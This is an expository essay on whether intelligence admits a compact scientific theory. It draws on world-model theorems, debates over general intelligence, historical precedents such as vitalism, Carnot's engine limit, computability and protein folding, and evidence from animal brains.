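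Salamon and colleagues argue that if one kind of general intelligence is useful for many learning tasks, then all those tasks must share what they call a general intelligibility, some regularity that the learner can exploit. A theory of intelligence would therefore have to be partly a theory of the world. Since people do learn many different things, this is a strong argument that such regularities exist, but it doesn't show how many there are. A learner could do well by relying on three regularities that a textbook could list, or on ten thousand small ones.

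### Agents that must contain a model of the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prove that an agent must have learned a model of the world if it reliably achieves a wide range of goals over many steps. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that a robot needs no internal model because it can look at the world itself.

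The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions available. The probabilities that link actions to results never change. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

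Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an agent that reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with 101 subgoals, the estimate of a probability that is really 0.5 is off by at most 0.075. With 10,001 subgoals, it is off by at most 0.0075. Even an agent that reaches only 10% of the best success rate on these longer goals must have the probability right to within about 0.022.

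The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that exclude each other. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, the agent can aim to open the door either at least 70 times in 100 pulls or fewer than 70 times. Its choice shows which result is more likely. Repeating the offer with other numbers shows where the agent switches goals, and therefore how often the lever works.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The estimates were still accurate, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the formula.

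A second theorem shows that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that cares only about the result of its next action, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent takes the action most likely to produce the result it wants, and does not need to know how much more likely that action is to work than the others. Far-sighted agents don't need precise knowledge of rare events either. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 90% agent with 101 subgoals could be wrong by 0.0015, about fifteen times the true figure.

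The result improves on the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a device that always does the same thing would count as a model under the older theorem.

In the theorem, "world model" means only a table of probabilities that an observer could recover from the agent's choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several things that researchers now call world models, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses such a table to plan. In theory, even a gigantic list of the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, so it does not show that capable agents resemble each other internally.

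The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which no animal does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to have removed this restriction. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents that can adapt when the environment changes must know which things cause which. An agent that only has to pursue new goals in an unchanging environment can know less. If smoke and fire always appear together, it may plan well without knowing which causes the other.

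This theorem comes closer to a principle of intelligence than AIXI does in one respect, because it applies to limited and imperfect agents whatever their design. But like the no-free-lunch theorems, it mostly shifts the question from how the mind works to what the world is like. The agent's model has to be about as complicated as the part of the world the agent deals with, and the theorem doesn't explain how an agent could learn such a model quickly.

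### Whether intelligence is one thing

The Legg-Hutter measure gives every agent a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such number must be arbitrary. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are vast numbers of goals and environments, and someone has to decide how to sort them into types and how much each type should count. One reasonable scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one would rank it very differently. Leike and Hutter's theorems about reference machines are an extreme, exact version of this point.

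Chilson and Schwitzgebel think humans seem to have general intelligence mainly because humans choose the tasks. Nobody can sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of π in their head, and nearly every human plan fails at the bottom of the sea. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman at some things and makes errors few humans would make at others. Such errors do not prove that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. A machine's high score on an IQ test also proves little, because the test may track other abilities in humans but not in machines.

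On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence with physical strength. Nobody can say whether a champion boxer is stronger than a champion weightlifter, but both are stronger than somebody's grandmother. "Strength" is a useful word because the abilities it covers are correlated. The essay gives a correlation of 0.76 between grip strength in people's left and right hands, and 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. It adds that the pattern extends beyond humans, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT.

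These figures support the word "intelligence" better than they support a compact theory. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed over a century ago that abilities can be correlated even if the mind is a collection of separate parts. Suppose a mind has 100 tricks, and people's skill at each one is unrelated to their skill at any other. If two tests each depend equally on 80 of these tricks, and have 60 in common, their scores will have a correlation of 60/80, or 0.75. A collection of separate tricks can therefore produce about the correlation seen in the SAT.

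The lack of a single scale for intelligence would not count much against a compact theory of it, either. One computer may be better at graphics and another at searching databases, with no fair way to say which is better overall, but the same principles explain both.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think it is general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he thought a brain could in principle learn anything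 computable given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about words, and supported his own choice of words with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, then a visual task that ends in a yes or a no is a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

such functions. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different arrangements, so it can carry out only a vanishingly small share of them. LeCun still holds this view, to judge by the title of a 2026 paper he wrote with three colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites.

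The calculation is correct, but it applies to every finite machine as well as to brains. Nearly all the functions in LeCun's count are patternless, as nearly all long strings are, and nobody will ever need to compute one. Hassabis and LeCun both accept that minds specialise in the tiny share of problems that have some structure. Whether intelligence has a compact theory depends on how much structure those problems have in common, which they did not discuss.

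## What the record of other sciences suggests

People have wrongly declared many things beyond human understanding, and some researchers take this as a reason to expect that science will explain intelligence too. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that such claims have "an extremely poor track record in the sciences". They grant that saying science has its limits may sound humble, but they think it sounds arrogant to say that scientists a million years from now will know little more about intelligence than people knew in 2025.

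### Vitalism

Their example is vitalism, the belief that living things depend on something beyond physics and chemistry. The physicist Lord Kelvin was still defending it in 1903, when he told a meeting of the University College Christian Association in London that biologists were coming back to a belief in "something beyond mere gravitational, chemical, and physical forces". According to *Life and Natural Law* (1903), a New Zealand newspaper's article on the controversy that followed, he saw no alternative besides a creative power or a chance meeting of atoms. In *Science Affirms Creative Power* (1903), Kelvin asked his audience to imagine atoms falling together of their own accord to make a crystal, a sprig of moss, a microbe or an animal. On the day these words appeared in print, he wrote to The Times to withdraw the crystal example, because he now thought atoms might form a crystal by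 chance, though not a sprig of moss.

By the time Kelvin spoke, chemists had been narrowing the gap between living and lifeless matter for decades. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, from ammonium cyanate. Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from simple inorganic materials in 1845, and in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with the juice of crushed yeast, which contained no living cells. Kelvin's choice between a creator and chance also left out natural selection, which Darwin had published 44 years earlier.

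The biologist Hans Driesch had a better argument that something other than a mechanism must guide an embryo. In 1891 he separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. He reasoned that nobody can cut a machine in half and get two working machines. The experiment was sound, but his conclusion was wrong, because each cell carries a full copy of the instructions for the whole animal.

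The defeat of vitalism shows that life has a definite structure, but it is weaker evidence that life has a compact theory. Brooks, in *What is it that makes something alive?*, accepts that molecular biology has explained life's mechanisms, but points out that nobody can predict whether a given arrangement of molecules will be alive or has built a living machine. Biologists have found some compact principles. The genetic code, for example, is a table of $4^3 = 64$ entries that nearly every organism shares. But they have no comparably short account of how a whole cell works.

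### The mysteries people remember

A later discovery can refute the claim that nobody will ever understand something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Suppose that in 1800 people declared 100 things unknowable and were right about 90 of them. By now scientists might have explained the other ten. A historian who listed the settled cases would then find ten wrong claims and no correct ones, because the 90 correct claims can never be settled.

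Ngo has a similar doubt about examples from technology. He told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that people had been far too pessimistic about aeroplanes, moon landings and nuclear energy. But he added that these examples feel somewhat cherry-picked, since people fifty years ago were probably far too optimistic about rockets and nuclear power.

A list that somebody drew up in advance would be a fairer test. The physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, a fierce opponent of vitalism, gave one to the Berlin Academy of Sciences in 1880. He named seven riddles and declared that science would never solve three of them: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He was unsure about free will. He considered the other three soluble, namely the origin of life, the apparent purposefulness of nature, and the origin of thought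 and language. Almost 150 years later, physicists know vastly more about matter than he did, but nobody has clearly refuted him on any of the three he gave up on. Seven riddles chosen by one man are a tiny sample. Still, they don't show that pessimists are nearly always wrong. (It is perhaps some comfort that he put thought among the soluble ones.)

The reasons pessimists gave are more informative than the number of times they were wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never know what the stars are made of, because nobody could fetch a sample. About 25 years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element absorbs its own particular colours of light, so a chemist could analyse the sun from a laboratory in Heidelberg. Comte had assumed that chemists would always need a sample, much as Driesch had assumed that a machine could not contain its own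 plans. Impossibility claims that have lasted usually came with a proof or an exact law. In 1882, for example, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass. Nobody has a comparable proof or law showing that intelligence lacks a compact theory. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt that something is unknowable just because it baffles us, but it is only weak evidence that a compact theory exists.

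### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Ngo also told Filan that the industrial revolution began before anybody had a precise concept of energy, and that a precise concept of intelligence might likewise come later. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, and the outside air pressure drove the piston down. In 1765 James Watt realised that most of the steam was wasted reheating the cylinder after each spray, and moved the condensation to a separate vessel.

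Engineers compared steam engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The figure rose from about 6 million in the 1760s to over 100 million for the best Cornish engines of the 1830s. A bushel of coal releases roughly a billion foot-pounds of heat, so efficiency went from under 1% to about 10%.

The theory arrived in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how good an engine could possibly be. In modern notation, an engine that takes heat from a source at temperature $T_h$ and gives off waste heat at $T_c$ can turn at most a fraction

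$$\eta = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, this is $1 - 303/373$, or about 19%. Steam at 150 °C raises the limit to 28%, which explains why engines with high-pressure steam had been doing better.

Carnot's argument doesn't depend on the details of valves or pistons. He imagined an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to pump heat from the cold side to the hot side. If another engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat it had used, and still have work to spare. The pair would run forever without fuel, so Carnot concluded that no engine could outperform the ideal one. He wrongly believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, but around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and Kelvin replaced this assumption and kept his conclusion.

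People had reasons before 1824 to suspect that there was a theory of engines to find. Every engine needed something hot and something cold. One simple measurement applied to all of them, and the same changes improved engines that different people had built. Many different attempts to build a perpetual motion machine had also failed, which suggested that a law made such machines impossible. The failures were so consistent that in 1775 the French Academy of Sciences refused to look at any more proposals.

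Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines didn't explain how to build parts such as valves, but real engines came close enough to it for it to be useful. The best Cornish engines reached about a third of the efficiency it allowed, and the formula showed that engineers should seek a bigger temperature difference rather than a better fluid than steam. The uncomputable agent AIXI is also an ideal, but it gives engineers no comparable figure.

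### The idea of a procedure before 1936

Mathematicians used step-by-step procedures for more than two thousand years before anyone defined what a procedure was. They had little need for a definition when they only wanted to show that a procedure existed, because they could write it down. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, somebody had to say exactly what all possible procedures have in common.

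Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each did so in 1936, in very different ways. Turing imagined a clerk who can see only a few symbols at once and be in only a limited number of states of mind, and reduced the clerk to a machine that reads and writes marks on a tape. To add 2 and 3, the machine starts with two marks, a gap and three marks, fills in the gap, and rubs out one mark at the end, which leaves five. Church had no machine. In his system, the number $n$ is the operation of doing something $n$ times over, and addition is the expression

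$$\lambda f.\,\lambda x.\; m\,f\,(n\,f\,x),$$

which applies $f$ to $x$ first $n$ times and then $m$ times more. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion from Jacques Herbrand, had already proposed a third definition, based on systems of equations. Emil Post independently arrived at something very close to Turing's machine. Church, Turing and Stephen Kleene proved that the main definitions pick out exactly the same functions, and every serious proposal since then has agreed with them.

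The agreement is impressive, though Church, Kleene and Gödel all knew each other's work. Gödel rejected Church's first proposal, and only Turing's analysis persuaded him.

The best evidence before 1936 was that people agreed about examples. Nobody disputed that long division is a procedure or that "guess the answer" isn't. Charles Babbage's plans for his Analytical Engine in the 1830s also suggested that a single machine might carry out any procedure. There is less agreement about intelligence. Timothy Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a collection of 70-odd definitions of it, and says that the word does not work in AI as "mass" and "charge" do in physics. Geoffrey Hinton thinks that today's language models are intelligent and understand language, while Yann LeCun has said that they are not as smart as a cat.

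Thermodynamics and computability are famous as precedents because they succeeded. Perfumers have worked for centuries, but nobody has found a short theory that predicts how a molecule will smell, and few people cite perfumery as a precedent.

### Protein folding

In 1977, before the outcome was known, Marr gave protein folding as an example of a problem that might have no clean theory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many influences act on the chain at once. Only a few of them matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, so a simplified theory that leaves any out is likely to fail.

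Biologists knew that a protein's chain of amino acids normally determines its shape, because Christian Anfinsen had unravelled a protein in the laboratory and watched it fold up again correctly. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find this shape by trying all the possibilities. If each of 100 links in the chain could take only three positions, there would be $3^{100}$ shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Even at ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take over $10^{27}$ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

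Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, which asks them to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score averages four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the share of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true position. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) In the hardest category, the winner's median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in that category and 92.4 across all targets, which is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method.

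AlphaFold 2 is a neural network with about 93 million weights, trained on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by then. For a new protein, it first collects related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these sequences contain clues about which parts lie close together. The network uses the clues to estimate how every pair of amino acids is related, and repeatedly adjusts the estimates so that any three amino acids can form a triangle in space. The last stage converts the estimates into positions, and the network repeats the whole process several times to refine the result.

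For this work, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. AlphaFold 3, also from 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. At CASP16, later that year, the assessors reported that predictors had found the right overall fold for every single-domain target. RNA, antibody binding, and proteins that switch between shapes remained difficult.

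Marr's guess has held up so far, since a very large program solved the problem and nobody has a short theory that does the same job. Physicists can say in one sentence that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, but like "take the opponent's king" in chess, this states the goal without giving a usable method of reaching it. In the 1990s physicists developed a short, general principle to explain why proteins fold quickly, which is that evolution has selected chains whose energy falls fairly smoothly towards the final shape. But this principle doesn't predict the shape of any particular protein.

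AlphaFold doesn't seem to have found a hidden theory of its own either, at least for how proteins bind other molecules. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the amino acids that hold the molecule ATP in place in one protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs mostly still predicted that ATP would bind in the same place, even when the changes should have made binding impossible, which suggests that they had learned where ATP usually binds but not why it binds there.

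AlphaFold's success is nevertheless only weak support for Marr, because a network trained on 170,000 examples would probably have done well even if a short theory existed. The fifty years of failed searches before it are better evidence, though Marr himself cautioned that a failed search does not prove there is nothing to find. He also wrote that the only virtue of a theory with no simpler description might be that it works. AlphaFold works so well that fewer people now have a reason to look for a simpler theory.

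### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Ngo used two other sciences to describe a disagreement among AI researchers. Momentum has an exact formula, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as useful to biologists, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality." He thought intelligence was more like fitness, since brains and neural networks are both messy. He admitted that people's success at tasks they never evolved for supports realism, but answered that animals can also thrive in new environments, even though fitness has no simple formula.

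The comparison is weaker than it looks, because fitness belongs to a compact theory even though it has no compact formula. Suppose that carriers of one gene leave on average $w_A$ offspring and carriers of its rival leave $w_B$. If $p$ is the first gene's share of the population, then after $t$ generations

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^{t} \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A gene with a 1% advantage that starts in one individual in 1,000 will reach half the population in about 700 generations. Biologists can measure the fitnesses $w_A$ and $w_B$ by counting offspring, without knowing why one gene does better, and the equation holds whatever the reason. The AI researcher Abram Demski made a related point in reply to Ngo. He was happy to say that rationality resembles fitness, because that would mean a theory like evolution remains to be found.

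Ngo accepted part of this and restated his view in 2020, distinguishing how something functions from what it is. Scientists, for example, worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related long before they knew that electricity in a wire is a flow of electrons. He thought the best way to reach a theory of what intelligence is would be to study how it functions. But he doubted that the theory would make sense at the limit of perfect rationality, just as "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything. When he talked to Filan, he compared studying that limit to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light.

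The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that sciences form levels. Fundamental physics is clean, and each level above it, from materials to planets to economies, is messier because scientists have to specify which part of the world they are describing. A general theory of planets can be simpler than a description of the earth. Mathematics is useful at every level, but at higher levels it becomes less accurate or needs many more numbers, which scientists have to measure, work out from lower levels, or both. In her view, the study of intelligence also has levels. The lowest is an abstract theory of rationality, which she considers even more fundamental than physics because it describes how anybody could come to know physics. This level includes Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI and general facts about limited computing power. Higher levels cover particular computers, bodies and goals.

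Kosoy's picture is a good answer to the argument that no clean theory exists at any level because brains are messy, since bridges are messy too and still obey Newton's laws. But it leaves open how much the bottom level explains. At that level, computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that takes $n^{100}$ steps passes this test, but it needs $10^{200}$ steps for a problem of size 100. What separates such a method from one anyone could use has to be explained at the higher levels, where Kosoy herself expects mess. If most of what makes people clever is at those levels, she could be right about the foundations and Ngo could still be right about people.

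*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, notes that the participants don't agree on what the dispute is about. It suggests that Ngo may doubt that a precise theory exists, whereas Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, doubts that one would help people build safe machines. Only Ngo's doubt is about whether the mind is knowable.

### Brooks's four explanations

Two well-known readings of AI's own history support different conclusions. In *The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks (2001) asked why artificial systems never worked as well as living ones. He considered four possible reasons: researchers had a few parameters wrong, their models were too simple, their computers were too slow, or they were missing something nobody had yet imagined.

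Brooks illustrated the last possibility with a simulation of bouncing balls whose programmers have left out mass. The balls fall correctly, and the error shows only when two of them collide. The missing ingredient might be physical, as Penrose and Chalmers have suggested for consciousness, or mathematical. Researchers had already tried catastrophe theory, chaos theory and wavelets, with disappointing results. In *A Talk with Rodney Brooks*, he also mentioned a possible mathematics of distributed systems and conceded that the question may have no answer.

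He modeled the missing idea on computation. He imagined scientists from a society without computers finding a working one. They could measure its signals for years, as neuroscientists do with brains, but he strongly suspected that they would have to reinvent the notion of computation before they could explain what the machine was doing. Such an idea need not be difficult, since a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned the notion of computation in a few days.

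Brooks thought it unlikely that neural networks would improve dramatically with five layers instead of the usual three, because somebody would have stumbled on the right combination already. He listed four things that no vision system of the time could do well: separate objects from their background, understand facial expressions, tell living things from non-living ones, and recognise objects in general. He suggested that an undiscovered mathematical principle might make all four possible. In 2012, however, a network with eight layers won the main contest in object recognition by a wide margin, and by 2015 the winner had 152. Networks now do all four tasks well. Researchers achieved this with more layers, more data, faster chips and some useful tricks, none of which is a new idea as fundamental as computation.

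He was more accurate about Go. He predicted that even a computer as powerful as a brain would not play it well by brute-force search alone. The program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 relied on trained networks to select which moves to search.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a different conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods which can use ever more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. He finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale.

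A short encyclopedia article, *Bitter lesson*, cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. But this shows only what researchers came to work on, and they might have been following fashion.

Sutton also writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. Marr had hoped for the opposite, and in 1977 he reported that many people expected to find a few important principles for organising and representing knowledge. One of his examples of a clean theory described solid shapes as generalised cylinders, which Sutton names among the ideas that computer vision has discarded.

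But Sutton doesn't think that everything about intelligence is complex. He wants researchers to build in only the methods that can find and capture complexity, and he names two kinds that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. If he is right, there may well be a compact theory of how a mind comes to know things, though not of what it knows. This would also explain how a few pages of training code can produce a network that nobody can summarise.

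Within a week, Brooks (2019) disagreed in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had not gone away, because people still design the networks. The best example is convolution, which Sutton himself says modern vision systems retain. A layer that connects every point of a 224 × 224 image to every point of an equally large output needs about 2.5 billion weights. A convolutional layer can use only nine by sliding one 3 × 3 filter across the whole image. This works because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right, a fact the designers built into the network by hand.

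Later work partly took even this example away from Brooks. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a general-purpose network with almost no built-in knowledge of images could beat convolutional ones if it trained on about 300 million pictures. With only 1.3 million, it did worse. Built-in knowledge was a substitute for data, and stopped being an advantage once there was enough data. Something similar may be happening with proteins. In 2025 researchers at Apple dropped AlphaFold's specialised machinery for triangles and related sequences, and came close to its accuracy with a more ordinary network. (They trained it partly on millions of structures that earlier programs had predicted, so it had some expert help.)

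Sutton's reading has been a much better prediction of how to build capable machines than Brooks's suggestion of missing mathematics. If building them had required a principle nobody had imagined, progress should have stalled without it, and it did not. But understanding the machines may still require such a principle. The scientists in Brooks's story could have copied the computer they found, and perhaps made it bigger and faster, without learning what it was doing.

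Nguyen describes present-day AI in similar terms. He writes that engineers now improve systems by testing and scaling them, which has reduced the need for explanations, and that networks may perform calculations for which "no succinct or human-comprehensible description may exist". He also names a few theories that predict well outside the range in which people developed them, including scaling laws and the mathematics of extremely wide networks. Scaling laws are a little like the old tables of engine duty, since both record a regular relation between input and output. Engineers kept such tables for decades before Carnot explained what limited the figures, but they could have kept them even if no explanation had existed.

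## Evidence from brains and animals

Before computers, only brains could learn a language or plan a journey. If intelligence has general principles, brains probably use them, and more than a century of research on brains and animal behaviour should have revealed some evidence of them.

### One tool or many

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares infer from the step from handaxes to nuclear reactors that evolution found some underlying pattern that is useful in many different tasks. Reading is a fair test of this, because people have written for only about 5,000 years, too short a time to evolve a brain area for reading. Literate adults nevertheless use much the same patch of the left visual cortex to recognise words, whatever script they read. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that learning to read repurposes tissue that already processed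 the shapes of objects and faces. Reading needs no new genes, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it does depend on older, more specialised tissue.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, think such equipment is nearly all there is. In their view evolution would not have produced a general reasoner, since a rule for choosing a good mate doesn't help in choosing food. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter give the right answer, D and 7. But if the cards stand for drinkers, and the rule is that anyone with a beer must be over 18, most people correctly check the beer drinker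 and the 16-year-old. Cosmides found a similar improvement with unfamiliar rules about who had earned a privilege in an imaginary tribe, and concluded that people have a special device for catching cheats.

Dan Sperber and colleagues later got most people to solve versions of the puzzle that involved no cheating, by wording the rule so that the right cards seemed relevant. The puzzle shows that people reason much better about some subjects than others, but it is weaker evidence for a mental device that detects cheats, and weaker still for a mind made only of such devices.

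Salamon and colleagues suggest how specialized mental devices could together produce a general ability. Human brains are excellent at old tasks such as seeing and navigating, but poor at long mental arithmetic. People may cope with new problems by reusing abilities they already have, as when someone pictures an abstract idea as a shape. A mind with 100 devices that could use any five in sequence would have $100^5$, or ten billion, possible procedures. Something would still have to choose a good procedure, and this is the general ability that Fodor thought nobody could explain.

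So the handaxe argument rules out a mind with a separate innate device for each task, but not one that combines a few hundred such devices. Part of the generality of human intelligence also comes from culture. *Homo sapiens* lived for roughly 300,000 years without building a nuclear reactor, and no one person could have designed one without centuries of other people's work in physics.

Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, argued that intelligence comes from a vast diversity of processes. Its secret, he wrote, is "that there is no trick", and he pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures. Michael Nielsen quotes him in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, and replies that comets and planets also behave very differently but obey one law of gravity. The regions of the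 brain might likewise be variations on one design.

### Seeing with the auditory cortex

If regions of the cortex share a design, a region that normally handles sound should be able to handle sight. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this on newborn ferrets in a study published in *Nature* in 2000. They removed the areas where fibres from the eye normally end and cut off the sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. The fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and the auditory cortex then received visual signals.

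Cells in a normal visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and cells that prefer similar angles lie close together in a pattern called an orientation map. A similar but less orderly map formed in the rewired auditory cortex. In a second experiment, the group rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light shown to the normal side. When the researchers showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly chose the spout for light.

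Nielsen calls the result astonishing but warns that the tests measured only very crude vision. The auditory cortex is also already wired quite similarly to the visual cortex, so the experiment doesn't show that any brain tissue could process images. In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed classic studies of this type and argued that brain regions do not take on new functions after such changes, but use capacities they already had. If they are right, that is a serious objection to claims that the brain can rewire itself at will, but it hardly affects the case for a shared design. If the auditory cortex could process images all along, then sight and sound have a good deal in common.

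The ferret experiments are some of the better evidence for a general principle of learning in the cortex. But they provide little evidence about reasoning, and the cortex is only one structure, which evolved in one group of animals.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Ravens plan ahead, crows make tools, and chickadees remember where they hid thousands of seeds. Their brains weigh a few grams and have nothing that looks like the neocortex, the six-layered sheet of nerve cells that mammals use for most of their thinking. Birds instead have clumps of cells in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, so early anatomists concluded that birds acted mostly by reflex.

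Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the long argument that followed. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in these clumps and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain in all vertebrates. He concluded that they had evolved separately.

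In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that bear on the dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick, mouse and gecko embryos with a chemical that marks cells formed at that moment, to see when each part of the adult circuit arose. In all three animals, the circuit has three parts: one receives signals from the senses, one combines them, and one sends the result to the rest of the brain.

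The animals build these stations very differently. The receiving cells form first in the chick's ridge, but a mouse makes other cortical cells before them. A single stem cell in a mouse can produce every type of excitatory cell in the circuit (cells that make other cells more active), while a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places. The chick's circuit also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. The excitatory cells differ between the species in which genes they use, but the inhibitory cells, which quieten other cells, are much the same.

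Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared chickens with mice and reptiles and found the same contrast, except that the excitatory cells of the hippocampal region, which is important for memory, had changed little. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control each cell type and found that some bird neurons resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

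Rueda-Alaña and colleagues think that the circuits evolved separately and became alike because they do the same job under the same constraints, though they admit that their methods cannot definitely rule out a common origin. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), one of them, Marco Grillo, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison also fits their origins, because both kinds of wing evolved from the same ancestral forelimb. Birds and mammals started with the same pallium and inhibitory cells, so they are not two independent cases of intelligence evolving.

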